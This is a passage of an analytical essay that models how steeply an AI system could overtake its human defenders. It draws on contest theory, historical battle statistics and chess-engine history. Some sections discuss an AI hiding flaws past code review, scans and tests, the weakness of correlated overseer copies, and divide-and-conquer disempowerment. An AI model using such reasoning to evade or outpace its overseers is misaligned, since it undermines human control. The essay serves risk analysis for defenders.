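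When two sides are nearly even, deciding a contest by the majority of n independent rounds multiplies the steepness of one round by about 0.8 × √n. The multiplier is 8 for 101 rounds and 25 for 1,001. If each round is a raffle with m = 1, an AI system goes from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning a best-of-101 as its strength grows 1.7-fold. If its strength doubles every four months, that takes three months, compared with 25 months for a single round.

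A long campaign in which an AI system has to outperform defenders on hundreds of separate occasions could therefore be steep even if each occasion is mostly luck. Whether it is depends on how independent the rounds are. If the results of any two rounds have a correlation of c, then n rounds count for as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

At a correlation of 0.1, 101 rounds count as about 9 independent ones. The side that wins 55% of rounds wins overall about 62% of the time instead of 84%, and the multiplier on steepness falls from 8 to about 2.4. Adding more rounds changes little, because the effective number of rounds can't exceed 1/c, where c is the correlation. That limit is 10 here, and 2 at a correlation of 0.5.

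Copies of one AI model are an obvious case of correlated rounds, because they have the same training and presumably many of the same blind spots. Suppose defenders ask 101 copies of an overseer to review a program and go with the majority. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the defenders have the equivalent of about nine independent reviewers, and a thousand more copies wouldn't get them to ten. A second model with different training, or a person, could add more than all those extra copies. The 0.1 is an illustration, and the real correlation probably varies a lot between tasks.

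Correlation also makes an attacker who relies on many attempts less likely to succeed at all. Suppose the chance of success per attempt averages 1% but varies between situations according to a beta distribution, so that attempts in the same situation have a correlation of 0.1. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts in the same situation is then about 21%, against 63% if the attempts were independent. However, once one attempt has succeeded, the next has an 11% chance of success instead of 1%.

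The results of successive battles also become correlated when players can see the score. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, study two equally matched players who choose how much effort to put into each battle of a series. An early lucky win worsens the loser's prospects, so the loser tries less hard and the leader wins more easily. In a tug-of-war, where a player wins by getting a certain number of battles ahead, the leader's chance of winning the next battle approaches certainty as the lead grows. Luck in the first few battles therefore matters more than it would if the battles were independent.

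This discouragement comes from weighing effort against expected gain, so it should affect any side that weighs the two, including an AI system. The discouragement also depends on the contest's rules. Deng and colleagues find that both players keep trying when the winner is the first to win a set number of battles in a row, because a single loss wipes out the leader's progress.

### Many targets and long plans

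An attacker often has several ways in and needs only one of them. If it has a chance p at each of n targets, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten targets, the attacker has an even chance overall when p is 6.7%. To reach that, the attacker needs about 7% of the defenders' strength at each target when m = 1, 42% when m = 3, and 77% when m = 10. Having many targets therefore brings the turning point forward a lot in a shallow contest but only a little in a steep one. As with repeated attempts at one target, it has less effect on how long the changeover takes. At m = 1, the changeover takes 4.6 doublings of strength with ten targets instead of 6.3, and even an unlimited number of targets shortens it by only 30%.

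Economists call this a weakest-link contest, because the defenders lose if any one point fails. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) found that the defender's payoff falls to zero when the number of fronts is large, even if the defender has an advantage on each of them. In the equilibrium of their model, the defender sometimes gives up without committing any resources.

The formula assumes that the attacker strikes every target at the same relative strength, but an attacker can also concentrate its forces. Suppose the defenders spread 100 units of strength evenly over ten targets. An attacker that puts 10 units into one target matches the defenders there and has an even chance of winning it, whatever the steepness. If it spreads its forces evenly instead, an even chance of winning at least one target takes about 7 units in total at m = 1, 42 at m = 3 and 77 at m = 10. Concentrating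 is therefore far better in a steep contest, though spreading out is slightly better in a raffle (m = 1).

*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* tests both cases in a laboratory experiment. In theory, attackers should strike at most one target when the stronger side always wins, and every target when each fight is a raffle, but the participants struck only one target in both cases. So the formula for n targets probably overstates what human attackers gain from having many options. An AI system that can run many copies cheaply might come closer to attacking every target at once.

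An attacker whose plan has many steps faces the opposite problem. If all n steps have to succeed, the plan's chance of success is p^n, so with ten steps the attacker needs a 93% chance at each one to have an even chance overall. That takes about 14 times the defenders' strength at m = 1, 2.4 times at m = 3, and 1.3 times at m = 10. Since this is the weakest-link contest with the two sides swapped, the changeover shortens by the same amount, but it happens at a much higher attacker strength.

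Oversight can work like either case. If an AI system has to get a hidden flaw past a code review, an automated scan and a test before release, the three checks are steps in a plan, and the defenders need only one of them to work. If it can hide flaws in a hundred programs and needs only one flaw to go undetected, the programs are targets. But an overseer who shuts the system down after catching one flaw takes away the remaining targets.

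Real attacks often combine both features, and the combination is much steeper than either one alone. With ten targets that each require ten successful steps, and m = 1 at every step, the attacker has an even chance when it is 3.2 times as strong as the defenders. Its chance rises from 10% to 90% as its strength grows 3.4-fold, which takes 1.75 doublings, or seven months at four months per doubling. A single contest with m = 3.6 is about as steep.

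Because the attacker must complete every step, its chance of success is negligible until it is good at each one. Then, with ten targets, a small chance per target quickly becomes a large overall chance. This calculation treats all hundred steps as independent. If every target has the same weakness, the ten targets amount to fewer than ten independent attempts, and the effect is smaller.

### Divided forces

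Under the square law, a force is weaker if its enemy can fight it in parts. In the example where 1,000 fighters beat 800 with 600 survivors, the smaller force would win if it could split the larger one into two groups of 500 and fight them one after the other. It would have √(640,000 − 250,000), or about 624, fighters left after the first fight and about 374 after the second. MacKay shows that splitting a force into N equal groups in this way divides its fighting strength by N. Under the linear law, splitting a force makes no difference. The 800 would have 300 left after fighting the first group, and the second group would beat them with 200 survivors.

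Under the same arithmetic, an attacker does better by concentrating its forces. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) considers an army that has to divide its troops between several battlefields before fighting starts. Under the square law with equal weapons, 50 attackers sent against 100 defenders eliminate about 13 of them, while 100 attackers eliminate all 100. So an army of 100 facing two garrisons of 100 destroys about 27 defenders if it splits evenly, and 100 if it attacks only one garrison.

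Slavík and Švígler prove that an army trying to inflict as many losses as possible always has an optimal plan in which every battlefield, with at most one exception, gets either nothing or just enough to wipe out the enemy there. Choosing the battlefields is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as their number grows.

Peter Park and Max Tegmark, two physicists at MIT, apply the idea of division to the politics of AI in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023). They model a conflict between a movement that wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers and a movement that wants AI to replace them. Each movement consists of equal parts, which fight one battle at a time along a line, like countries that an invading army crosses one after another. The winner of a battle moves the front forward by one part, and a movement loses when the front has passed through all its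 parts.

Each battle is a contest in the ratio form between one part from each side. If the replacement movement has s times the total strength of the other, and the restricting movement has j parts against its k, then the replacement movement's odds in each battle are r = (s × j/k)^(1/R). Park and Tegmark call R the randomness parameter, and 1/R has the same role as m. The restricting movement's chance of winning the whole conflict is:

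(1 − r^j) / (1 − r^(j + k))

When the battle odds are even (r = 1), the chance is j/(j + k). Another parameter, for a defender's advantage, shifts the log-odds in favour of whichever side is fighting on its own ground.

Suppose the replacement movement is four times as strong but has ten parts. The restricting movement's chance then depends heavily on its own unity:

| Parts in the restricting movement | Chance of winning, steepness 1 per battle | Chance of winning, steepness 3 per battle |
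|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 94% |
| 2 | 39% | 74% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.3% |

The sharp drop comes between two and three parts, because each part is stronger than the opposing part it meets when there are two, but weaker when there are three. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best when the opponent is strong enough, and that the chance of winning falls towards zero as the number of parts grows. Against a weaker opponent, some division can help, because a movement with more parts can lose more battles and still win. If the replacement movement is only twice as strong, the chance of winning at steepness 1 is 84% with two parts and 80% with one.

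The model also creates steepness of its own. If both sides have k parts, the odds of winning the whole conflict are the odds of winning one battle raised to the power k. With ten parts on each side, a series of raffles becomes a contest with a steepness of 10. Such a conflict takes a hundred battles on average between equal sides, so its steepness is close to that of the best-of-101.

Nobody has estimated s, R or the number of parts for a real conflict over AI. The model concerns two groups of people, so applying it to an AI system that acts against its defenders requires treating the system's copies, or its allies, as the parts on one side. If the copies all work together as a single part, the united defenders in the table no longer benefit from facing a divided opponent, and their chance at steepness 1 falls from 60% to 20%. Park and Tegmark offer historical cases in support, including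 the Napoleonic Wars and corporate campaigns that split environmental movements, but describe this support as preliminary.

The second half of their paper is about why people don't unite when it would help them. Each member gives up something now and benefits only if the movement wins, and any member can veto uniting. A self-interested member agrees if the value of victory, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, exceeds what they give up. People who discount the future heavily or underestimate the harm refuse, and so do those who think they would gain from the other side's victory.

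Members' willingness to make sacrifices for unity also depends on how strong they believe the other side is. In the example with ten opposing parts, a member who believes the other side is 100 times as strong expects to lose with or without unity. One who believes it is a tenth as strong expects at least a 99% chance of winning either way. Neither has a reason to make sacrifices for unity. Only members who think the contest is fairly close have one, and the steeper the contest, the narrower the range of relative strength in which it is actually close.

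## How steep wars and battles have been

Lanchester's equations, when modified to include luck, imply an exponent of 10 or more for two forces of 100 fighters. Estimates from historical battles are far lower, though they depend heavily on how researchers measure strength. These estimates are also scarce. Jia and colleagues contrast the rich theory of contests with the few attempts to fit the formulas to data.

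### Battles

Hwang (2009) made one of those attempts in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*. His main dataset covers 315 battles in the European wars of the seventeenth century, taken from a catalogue Bodart published in 1908. It gives the winner, the loser and the number of soldiers on each side, about 21,000 on average. Hwang tossed a coin to decide which side's point of view to record each battle from. He also added terms for particular armies and wars, because some armies fought better than others of the same size.

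In the ratio form, his estimate of the exponent m is 0.70. A side with twice as many soldiers won about 62% of the time, so extra soldiers improved the odds of winning less than extra tickets do in Tullock's raffle.

His second dataset has 188 observations from the Second World War, which Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, published in 1987. It measures strength by "combat power", an index that combines troops and weapons with circumstances such as terrain. Here the estimate of m is 3.42. The two figures have very different consequences:

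| | Seventeenth century, by number of soldiers | Second World War, by combat power |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of m | 0.70 | 3.42 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.47 to 0.94 | 2.1 to 4.7 |
| Chance of winning with 1.5 times the opponent's strength | 57% | 80% |
| With twice the strength | 62% | 91% |
| With three times the strength | 68% | 98% |
| Doublings of strength from a 10% to a 90% chance | 9.0 | 1.9 |

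Hwang suggests that a slight lead brings a tremendous advantage only in the Second World War data. Battles may have become steeper, but the two exponents are also based on different measures of strength. A count of soldiers leaves out guns, training and terrain, while combat power includes at least some of these. A better measure of strength would give a higher exponent even if the battles of both periods were equally steep.

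The second estimate could also be too high. Dupuy compared the fighting efficiency of both sides in 81 engagements of 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently outperformed the Allies. If he used comparisons like these to adjust the index, it would partly reflect who won and so predict the winner too well.

Hwang also tested whether the difference or the ratio form of the contest success function fits better. He built a more general formula with an extra parameter that is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. For the seventeenth-century battles, he estimated this parameter at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with the ratio form and far from the difference form.

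The best-fitting ratio form makes the recorded results about 300,000 times as probable as the best-fitting difference form does, but it picks the winner in only 213 of the 315 battles, seven more than the difference form. Both forms are helped by the terms for armies and wars. Hwang calls his conclusion tentative and notes that seventeenth-century wars may be peculiar. He couldn't repeat the comparison for the Second World War because those data contain only ratios of combat power.

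Jia and colleagues are more pessimistic, calling the leading formulas "practically indistinguishable with data". But most of the evidence they cite compares the logistic and normal curves, which have almost the same shape. For example, an analysis of the 1986 National League baseball season found very little difference between the two. The ratio and difference forms make different predictions when the same lead occurs in both small and large battles, which is probably why Hwang could tell them apart.

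### Disputes between states

Political scientists usually measure a state's power with the Composite Index of National Capability. The index averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The capability ratio compares two states' scores.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars. They found it "barely better than random guessing". If we used this ratio as the measure of relative strength and fitted the ratio form, the exponent would have to be close to zero.

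Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same underlying data. *The Balance of Power and War* describes their method as using each component of the index as a separate predictor of victory. The new score predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. They also substituted it into 18 other studies that control for power, and it usually improved the fit, including on data not used to fit the models.

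Much of the ratio's failure therefore came from how it combines the counts. Its fixed weights treat steel production as equally important in every period and every kind of dispute, while a learned formula can vary that importance. But a tenfold gain over a measure that barely beats guessing can still be modest, so the learned formula probably leaves much of the outcome unexplained. Many militarised disputes also end without a clear winner, and a formula that allows only victory and defeat can't describe those.

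Other measures of power include gross domestic product (GDP) and, as Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed, GDP minus what a population needs for bare subsistence. These measures are still poor guides to what an army can do in a particular place. *Deficiency of Disparity* makes the same criticism of predictions based on broad metrics such as GDP, using the Russo-Japanese War, Afghanistan and Ukraine as cases. It attributes the outcomes to doctrine, readiness, geopolitical constraints and the ability to project power over a distance.

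Economic historians put more weight on resources. *Cliometric Approaches to War* reports that recent research on the world wars has highlighted how important resources were in deciding them. The two views can be reconciled, because a long war between fully mobilised economies gives each side years to turn steel and people into fighting strength, and many battles over which luck can average out. A short war far from home does not allow that much time or that many battles.

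### The three-to-one rule

Military planners have a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Its exact origin is unclear. Officers passed it on as practical wisdom, and during the Cold War American analysts argued over whether it meant that NATO could hold off a larger Soviet force.

The three-to-one rule gives only one point on the curve, so it isn't a full contest success function. Planners may mean that an attacker has an even chance at three to one, which would show how large the defender's advantage is but not how steep the contest is. Or they may mean that an attacker with three times the strength can rely on winning. If "rely on" means a 90% chance, and equal forces have an even chance, then the steepness m is 2, because the strength ratio of 3 must be squared to give odds of 9 to 1.

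The battle record supports neither reading. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, discusses a review by the military strategy scholar Stephen Biddle and reports that nobody has found empirical support for the three-to-one rule. In the seventeenth-century battles Hwang studied, a side with three times as many soldiers won about 68% of the time, but he didn't separate attackers from defenders, so this is only indirect evidence about the rule.

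In *Military Power* (2004), as Hwang summarises it, Biddle argues that "force employment" is a key determinant of who wins modern wars. Force employment means the doctrine and tactics that armies use, such as whether troops spread out and take cover or advance in the open. Depending on how the two sides employ their forces, superior numbers can be almost irrelevant.

Biddle's argument is compatible with a steep contest. Suppose good tactics make each soldier five times as effective. An army outnumbered three to one then has 1.7 times its enemy's strength, and at m = 3.42 it wins about 85% of the time. Strength largely determines the outcome in this example, and tactics affect strength more than numbers do. A historian who counted only soldiers would see a small army beat a large one and might conclude that strength hardly matters.

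The evidence for force employment isn't strong either. According to the Dupuy Institute, Biddle calls the record of predictions based on it "poor" and considers none of the competing approaches empirically proven. In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and included force size and non-material factors among the possible causes of success. They report that their results contradict the emphasis on technology in the literature of the time.

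### Why counts can make a steep contest look flat

The first reason Jia and colleagues give for distrusting estimates like these is that nobody observes effort directly. Researchers use substitutes, such as the number of soldiers in a battle or casualties in a civil war, and leave out morale, intelligence and logistics because they are hard to quantify.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true relative strength of two sides is the ratio of their headcounts multiplied by an uncounted factor, which covers everything from training to terrain. Suppose also that the logarithm of this factor follows a normal curve around zero with standard deviation σ, and has nothing to do with the headcounts. A researcher who fits the ratio form to headcounts alone will then find approximately this exponent:

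apparent m = m / √(1 + 0.39 × m² × σ²)

If the uncounted factor typically doubles or halves a side's relative strength, σ is 0.69. A true m of 1 then appears as 0.9, a true m of 3 as 1.8, and a true m of 10 as 2.2. Even if the stronger side always won, the apparent m would be only 2.3. Mismeasurement therefore lowers the apparent m far more in steep contests than in shallow ones, and above a certain point it is hard to tell a steep contest from a very steep one using the data.

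This probably doesn't fully explain the estimate of 0.70 from Hwang's seventeenth-century data. To make a contest with m = 3.42 look that flat, the uncounted factor would typically have to change relative strength about ninefold. That seems too much for European armies of the same century, especially since Hwang's terms for armies and wars already capture some of the differences in quality.

Selection could account for some of the rest. Commanders who expect to lose usually try to avoid battle, so the record contains few hopeless fights. If m = 10 and each side fights only when it has at least a 30% chance of winning, every recorded battle has a relative strength between 0.92 and 1.09. An army outnumbered two to one then appears in the record only if its training, position or commander makes up almost all of the difference. Because it wins at least 30% of those battles, the larger army's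 odds are at most 7 to 3, and a researcher counting only soldiers would find an exponent of at most about 1.2.

Selection has this effect only when strength is also mismeasured. A researcher who could measure true strength would still see the chance of winning rise from 30% to 70% across that narrow range, and could recover the m of 10 from a large enough sample. Individual battles would still be hard to predict because all of them would be close. An accurate measure of power can therefore predict outcomes badly even when the contest is steep.

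Several findings suggest that states avoid fights they expect to lose. Coe and Dalton (2023) note that wars are exceptionally rare, while almost all states arm almost all the time. They estimate that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war between 1960 and 2008. *Military Spending and War* finds that higher military spending reduces conflict between pairs of states. *State Capacity*, which draws on 374 battles from early modern Europe, presents a model in which internally divided states rationally drop out of the competition as money becomes critical to winning.

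Ewerhart describes a subtler kind of selection in his analysis of the difference form. In the outcome he calls insurgency, the stronger side always commits the same forces. The weaker side chooses at random, usually committing nothing but occasionally attacking with more than the stronger side has in place. A record of such a conflict would contain only the days when the weaker side had the larger force on the spot, so comparing the two sides' total resources would be misleading about every battle in it.

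The selection argument has limits. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that scholars still disagree about whether disputes are more likely between equal or unequal states. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their better measure of power, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits held most of the power. A dominant state that is unhappy with its share has a reason to start a dispute, so some lopsided cases enter the record. Nobody has corrected Hwang's estimates for selection, and the size of the bias is unknown.

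Jia and colleagues also list feedback during the contest as a problem. Each side watches how it is doing and adjusts its effort. A losing general may call up reserves, so that the side already in trouble ends up with the larger headcount, which makes troop numbers look less useful than they were.

Basketball has the reverse problem, because teams that are far ahead rest their best players. In a study of the National Basketball Association, Jia therefore excluded every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters. He also excluded games after 31 March, when some teams have already secured a playoff place and others have no hope of one. Historians rarely know the state of a battle three-quarters of the way through, so they can't filter their data this way.

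The other remedy is what economists call an instrument, something that changes one side's effort without otherwise affecting the result. Researchers on civil conflict have used rainfall, but an equivalent for battles would be hard to find because rain affects both armies.

### Counting chips and copies

Counts of AI strength have much the same weakness as counts of soldiers. Analysts can count the chips in a data centre, the copies of a model running on them, or the model's benchmark score, but none of these measures how well anyone uses the system in a particular contest. Budgets and staff numbers don't measure how well the defenders use their resources either. Such counts may well predict the winner as loosely as counts of soldiers do, even if the contest is steep.

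History also suggests a delay between having a new weapon and using it well. Dupuy, in a passage that the Dupuy Institute reproduces, wrote that military organisations have typically failed to exploit new weapons fully. He attributed many inconclusive battles to a mismatch between weapons and tactics. Similarly, an AI system's strength could lag behind its capability for a time, and defenders' strength could lag behind the tools that AI developers give them.

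Putting a loose historical relationship into the changeover formula would be a mistake, though. With m = 0.70 and a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a changeover of 36 months. But that exponent describes an average over many pairs of opponents, each with its own uncounted advantages. When one series of AI systems faces one group of defenders, those advantages may stay roughly constant while the systems' strength doubles. If they do, the changeover depends on the true steepness, and at m = 10 it takes two and a half months.

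The uncounted factors mainly make it uncertain when attackers will reach parity with defenders. If these factors typically change relative strength ninefold in either direction, they move parity about 13 months earlier or later. Successful attacks across a hundred companies with different uncounted advantages might therefore increase gradually over several years, even though each company went from nearly safe to nearly always losing within a few months. An analyst who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that the contest was shallow, and each company would expect far more warning than it would get.

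Operators of an overseer can avoid some of these problems by staging contests that no general would choose to fight. They can test the same overseer against AI systems much weaker or much stronger than it, and estimate strength from the results, as Elo ratings do. But if AI systems misbehave only where they expect to succeed, records of real incidents are as selective as the record of battles.

Staged tests still need some wins on each side to measure the size of a lead. Jia and colleagues cite a condition from the mathematician Lester Ford: if one group of contestants wins every match against another, no finite set of ratings fits best, because doubling the winners' strengths always makes the results more probable. If an overseer has caught every attempt in testing, the number of attempts therefore sets a lower limit on its lead, but the record sets no upper limit, so its operators can't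 tell how many doublings separate the two sides.

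## How quickly machines have overtaken human opponents

Board games have the clearest records of machines overtaking human opponents, and chess has the longest. The records are clear because the rules stay the same, the results have dates, and Elo ratings put both sides on one scale. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by 10. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning multiplies the odds by 81, which takes a gain of 763 points.

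### Chess by the ratings

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, estimates that machines took about 49 years to cross the whole range of human skill at chess. In 1957, a program played at about 800 Elo, the level of a beginner. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902, passing the highest rating any person had held until then, Garry Kasparov's 2851. That is an average gain of about 43 points a year.

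The start and end dates are both debatable. The rating for 1957 comes from a graph in a 1999 book that gives no source for it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats 1997 as the year chess programs became superhuman, because that was when Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat Kasparov in a match. According to the 2020 estimate, though, winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

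Neither figure is a changeover time. The 49 years cover about 2,100 points, from the weakest players to the best, but any one opponent has a single level of skill. The best source for the changeover is the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. The association played programs against each other in thousands of games on standard computers, and calibrated the ratings in 2000 with games against people. The list's top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, or 54 points a year. At that rate, the top program's odds against a fixed opponent double every 2.2 years.

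If we take these ratings at face value, we can calculate how two human players of constant skill would have done. One is rated 2500, the minimum for a grandmaster, and the other has Kasparov's rating of 2851. A draw counts as half a win.

| End of year | Best program's rating | Expected score of a player at 2500 | Expected score of a player at 2851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2138 | 89% | 98% |
| 1995 | 2306 | 75% | 96% |
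| 2000 | 2607 | 35% | 80% |
| 2005 | 2808 | 15% | 56% |
| 2010 | 3227 | 1.5% | 10% |

The weaker grandmaster's score falls from about 90% to about 10% between 1990 and 2006. The stronger player's falls by the same amount between 1998 and 2008.

The second changeover is faster mainly because the top rating rose by 303 points in 2008, which cut the stronger player's expected score from 38% to 10%. AI Impacts counts this jump as equal to four years of normal progress, in a series that is otherwise very regular. The jump happened because a much better version of Rybka came out and the association moved some programs to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by about 120 points. The top rating gained only three points over the next five years.

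### When grandmasters lost their lead

The AI researcher Andy Jones claims that chess engines gained 50 Elo points a year, and that a grandmaster who won 90% of games against a computer in 2000 lost 90% of them ten years later. These claims conflict. Ten years at 50 points a year is 500 points, which would reduce the grandmaster's win rate from 90% to 34%. At that rate, falling to 10% would take about 15 years.

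The rate of 50 a year is close to the Swedish figure, but the starting date is wrong. To score 90% against the best program on the 2000 list, a player would have needed a rating of 2989, and the highest anyone had reached by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Grandmasters also fell far short of 90% in Dortmund in July 2000, when the program Deep Junior played nine of them, with an average rating of 2702, and scored exactly half the points.

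Grandmasters dominated about ten years earlier. *Man vs Machine* (Sonas, 2003), a series of articles by the chess statistician Jeff Sonas, put the gap in the early 1990s at roughly 300 rating points in the humans' favour, which means a score of 85 to 15. In the first Harvard Cup, in 1989, American grandmasters scored 13.5 points out of 16 (84%) against a field of programs.

The end date is harder to fix, because the last major match on equal terms took place in 2006. The Swedish list implies that an ordinary grandmaster would have scored under 2% by 2010. Handicap games also suggest a large gap. From 2007, Rybka played grandmasters who were given a starting advantage, and Jaan Ehlvest lost a match to it even with an extra pawn. So grandmasters' scores probably fell from 90% to 10% over about 15 years, between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. This matches Jones's rate of improvement but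 not his dates.

Simon Lermen compared the sudden human defeat by AI that he warns of to chess ratings, but machines took roughly two decades to overtake most chess players.

### Progress against people

Games against people show slower progress than the Swedish list does. For the second part of the series, published by the chess news site and software company ChessBase, Sonas collected 742 games from the previous fifteen years in which one of the top eight engines played a person with an international rating. The engines' performance improved by roughly 30 points a year. At that rate, the changeover takes 25 years.

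The Harvard Cup gives nearly the same result. The programs' share of the points rose from 16% to 35% over its six events between 1989 and 1995, with some reversals. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of that share rises by 31 Elo points a year. The close agreement is partly luck, because the events were small, with only 16 games in each of the first two.

One possible reason for the difference is that a program's lead over other programs overstates its lead over people. Sonas (2003) reported early evidence of this in *Computers vs computers and humans*. The strongest programs did progressively worse than expected against people when their rating advantage was over 100 points, and better than expected against players above 2600. For example, the program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in a tournament in Argentina against opponents with an average rating of 2445, then got the same score against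 opponents about 120 points weaker. The Elo formula predicted a second score of about 92%.

Ten games can't establish much, and Sonas described the research as unfinished. But if the pattern is real, a person's expected score against chess programs changes more slowly with rating than the Elo formula assumes, and a program must gain more than 763 points on the programs' scale to cut that score from 90% to 10%.

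Grandmasters also adapted by playing conservatively against programs, aiming for slow advantages that lay beyond the programs' search depth. Sonas thought that top players were improving about as fast as the programs. He found that engines had made no progress in the previous three years against opponents rated above 2550. Players rated between 2550 and 2700 still scored 35% to 40%, as they had a few years before. Based on the Swedish ratings, the score of a player in the middle of that range should have dropped from 53% in 2000 to 28% in 2003.

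Sonas concluded that machines would not inevitably surpass people, and that the best players and programs might still be level in ten years. He also noted that engines had begun to dominate players outside the world's top 200. ChessBase's *Sensational computer victory at GM tournament* (2003) describes one such result, in which Brutus, an experimental machine, won a grandmaster tournament by two points. Sonas's forecast failed within about three years, when the best players started losing too.

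He had probably read too much into a short record. If engines gained 30 rating points a year, an even score would rise to 63% over three years. But if a researcher has 50 games from the beginning of the period and 50 from the end, and half the games are draws, luck alone typically shifts the difference between the two scores by about 7 percentage points. A real gain of 13 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Defenders who see no decline in their own results over a few years should be similarly careful about concluding that they are keeping up.

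The Aegon tournaments in The Hague show that results can also understate machines' progress when their human opponents get stronger. Equal numbers of people and programs took part, and the programs' share of the points was 44% in 1990, 50% in 1994 and 50.5% in 1997. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by 280 points in the same period. The early human players were mostly local, with some specialists in playing against computers, and masters and grandmasters joined later.

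### The matches of 1996 to 2006

The main public matches involved world champions and other leading grandmasters:

| Date | Contest | Machines' score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| 1997 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 3.5 of 6 | 58% |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz against Vladimir Kramnik | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| January 2003 | Deep Junior against Kasparov | 3 of 6 | 50% |
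| November 2003 | X3D Fritz against Kasparov | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| October 2004 | Three programs against three grandmasters | 8.5 of 12 | 71% |
| June 2005 | Hydra against Michael Adams | 5.5 of 6 | 92% |
| November 2005 | Three programs against three grandmasters | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz against Kramnik | 4 of 6 | 67% |

The machines' share of the points rose from a third in the first match to two-thirds in the last, a gain of about 240 Elo points in ten years. That is 24 a year, slower than the rate from any of the other measures. But luck typically moves a six-game result by 14 percentage points when scores are this close to even and half the games are drawn, so the true rate could be far higher.

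The table also shows that the outcome of a match changes faster than the outcome of a game. Playing many rounds makes a contest steeper, as with the best-of-101 contests in the section on steepness, and draws make it steeper still because each game's result varies less. If half the games are draws, a machine goes from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning a six-game match by gaining about 270 points, compared with 763 for a single game without draws. Gaining 270 points takes nine years at 30 points a year, or five at 54. People who followed only match results would therefore have seen a much quicker change than people who followed the points scored in each game.

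A defender's record also depends on how draws are counted. Kramnik lost two games and drew four in 2006, so he succeeded in two-thirds of his games if a defender only has to avoid losing, but in none if a defender has to win. The last known win by a person against a top program under normal tournament conditions was Ruslan Ponomariov's, against Fritz in November 2005. Security resembles playing for a draw, because it is enough to keep an intruder from reaching its goal. Oversight is closer to needing a win, because an overseer has to detect misconduct as well as survive it.

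Match conditions varied, and some heavily favoured one side. In 1997 Kasparov couldn't study Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his and modify the program between games. In 2002 Kramnik's opponents froze the program's code before the match and gave him a copy to practise with for several months. If a game went past 56 moves, he could also adjourn overnight and analyse the position with his copy. The match ended 4–4. Security staff who can test an AI system thoroughly before facing it have the kind of preparation that Kramnik had and Kasparov lacked.

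Human inconsistency also affected the results. Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game of the 2006 match. ChessBase's *Kasparov vs Deep Junior ends in 3-3 draw* reports that commentators were predicting good winning chances for Kasparov when the two sides agreed to the draw that ended the January 2003 match. Kasparov said afterwards that he had feared making a blunder. A program doesn't get tired in the sixth game, so a human player of equal average skill has more to fear from a long and tense position.

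### Chess against computing power

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, put the gain in chess from each doubling of hardware at 30 to 60 Elo points. A doubling would add 120 points at a steepness of m = 1, so the steepness of chess with respect to computing power is only 0.25 to 0.5.

Chess is a very shallow contest when we measure strength by computing power. With the software unchanged, a program would need 13 to 25 doublings of computing power to go from winning 10% of games against a fixed opponent to winning 90%. Thirteen doublings multiply computing power by about 8,000, and 25 multiply it by more than 30 million. If computing power doubled every two years, this improvement would take 25 to 50 years.

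The actual changeover was quicker because the software improved too. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in 1997. Pocket Fritz 4, which ran on a mobile phone in 2009, examined fewer than 20,000, yet it scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires, with a performance rating of 2898. If the phone program was at least as strong as Deep Blue, better software made up for a 10,000-fold drop in speed. By Grace's figures, that drop should have lowered playing strength by 400 to 800 points, so software improvements added at least 33 to 66 points a year over the twelve years. The estimate is rough because programs differ in how much work they do on each position.

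Machines took about four decades to go from beginner to champion in chess and about two in backgammon, and poker programs seemed to have progressed similarly. Grace argued that if narrow systems cross the human range slowly, a general AI system would probably take some time to go from the least skilled work to AI research.

Grace also gave a reason to doubt this. The algorithms people think with might gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. A rough chain of estimates put the gain from doubling the size of a human brain at 300 Elo points, which would be a steepness of 2.5. The chain multiplies a modest correlation between brain size and intelligence by a change in size far outside the human range, then converts intelligence into chess skill using a figure that its source didn't justify. Grace called the steps problematic but suggestive. They show that the speed of a changeover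 could depend heavily on the method that produces the growth, but they are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

### How much a head start is worth

Players have long played handicap games, or games at odds, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. These games are a useful model for defenders, who often have advantages that don't depend on skill, such as control over the building, the power supply or the AI system's permissions.

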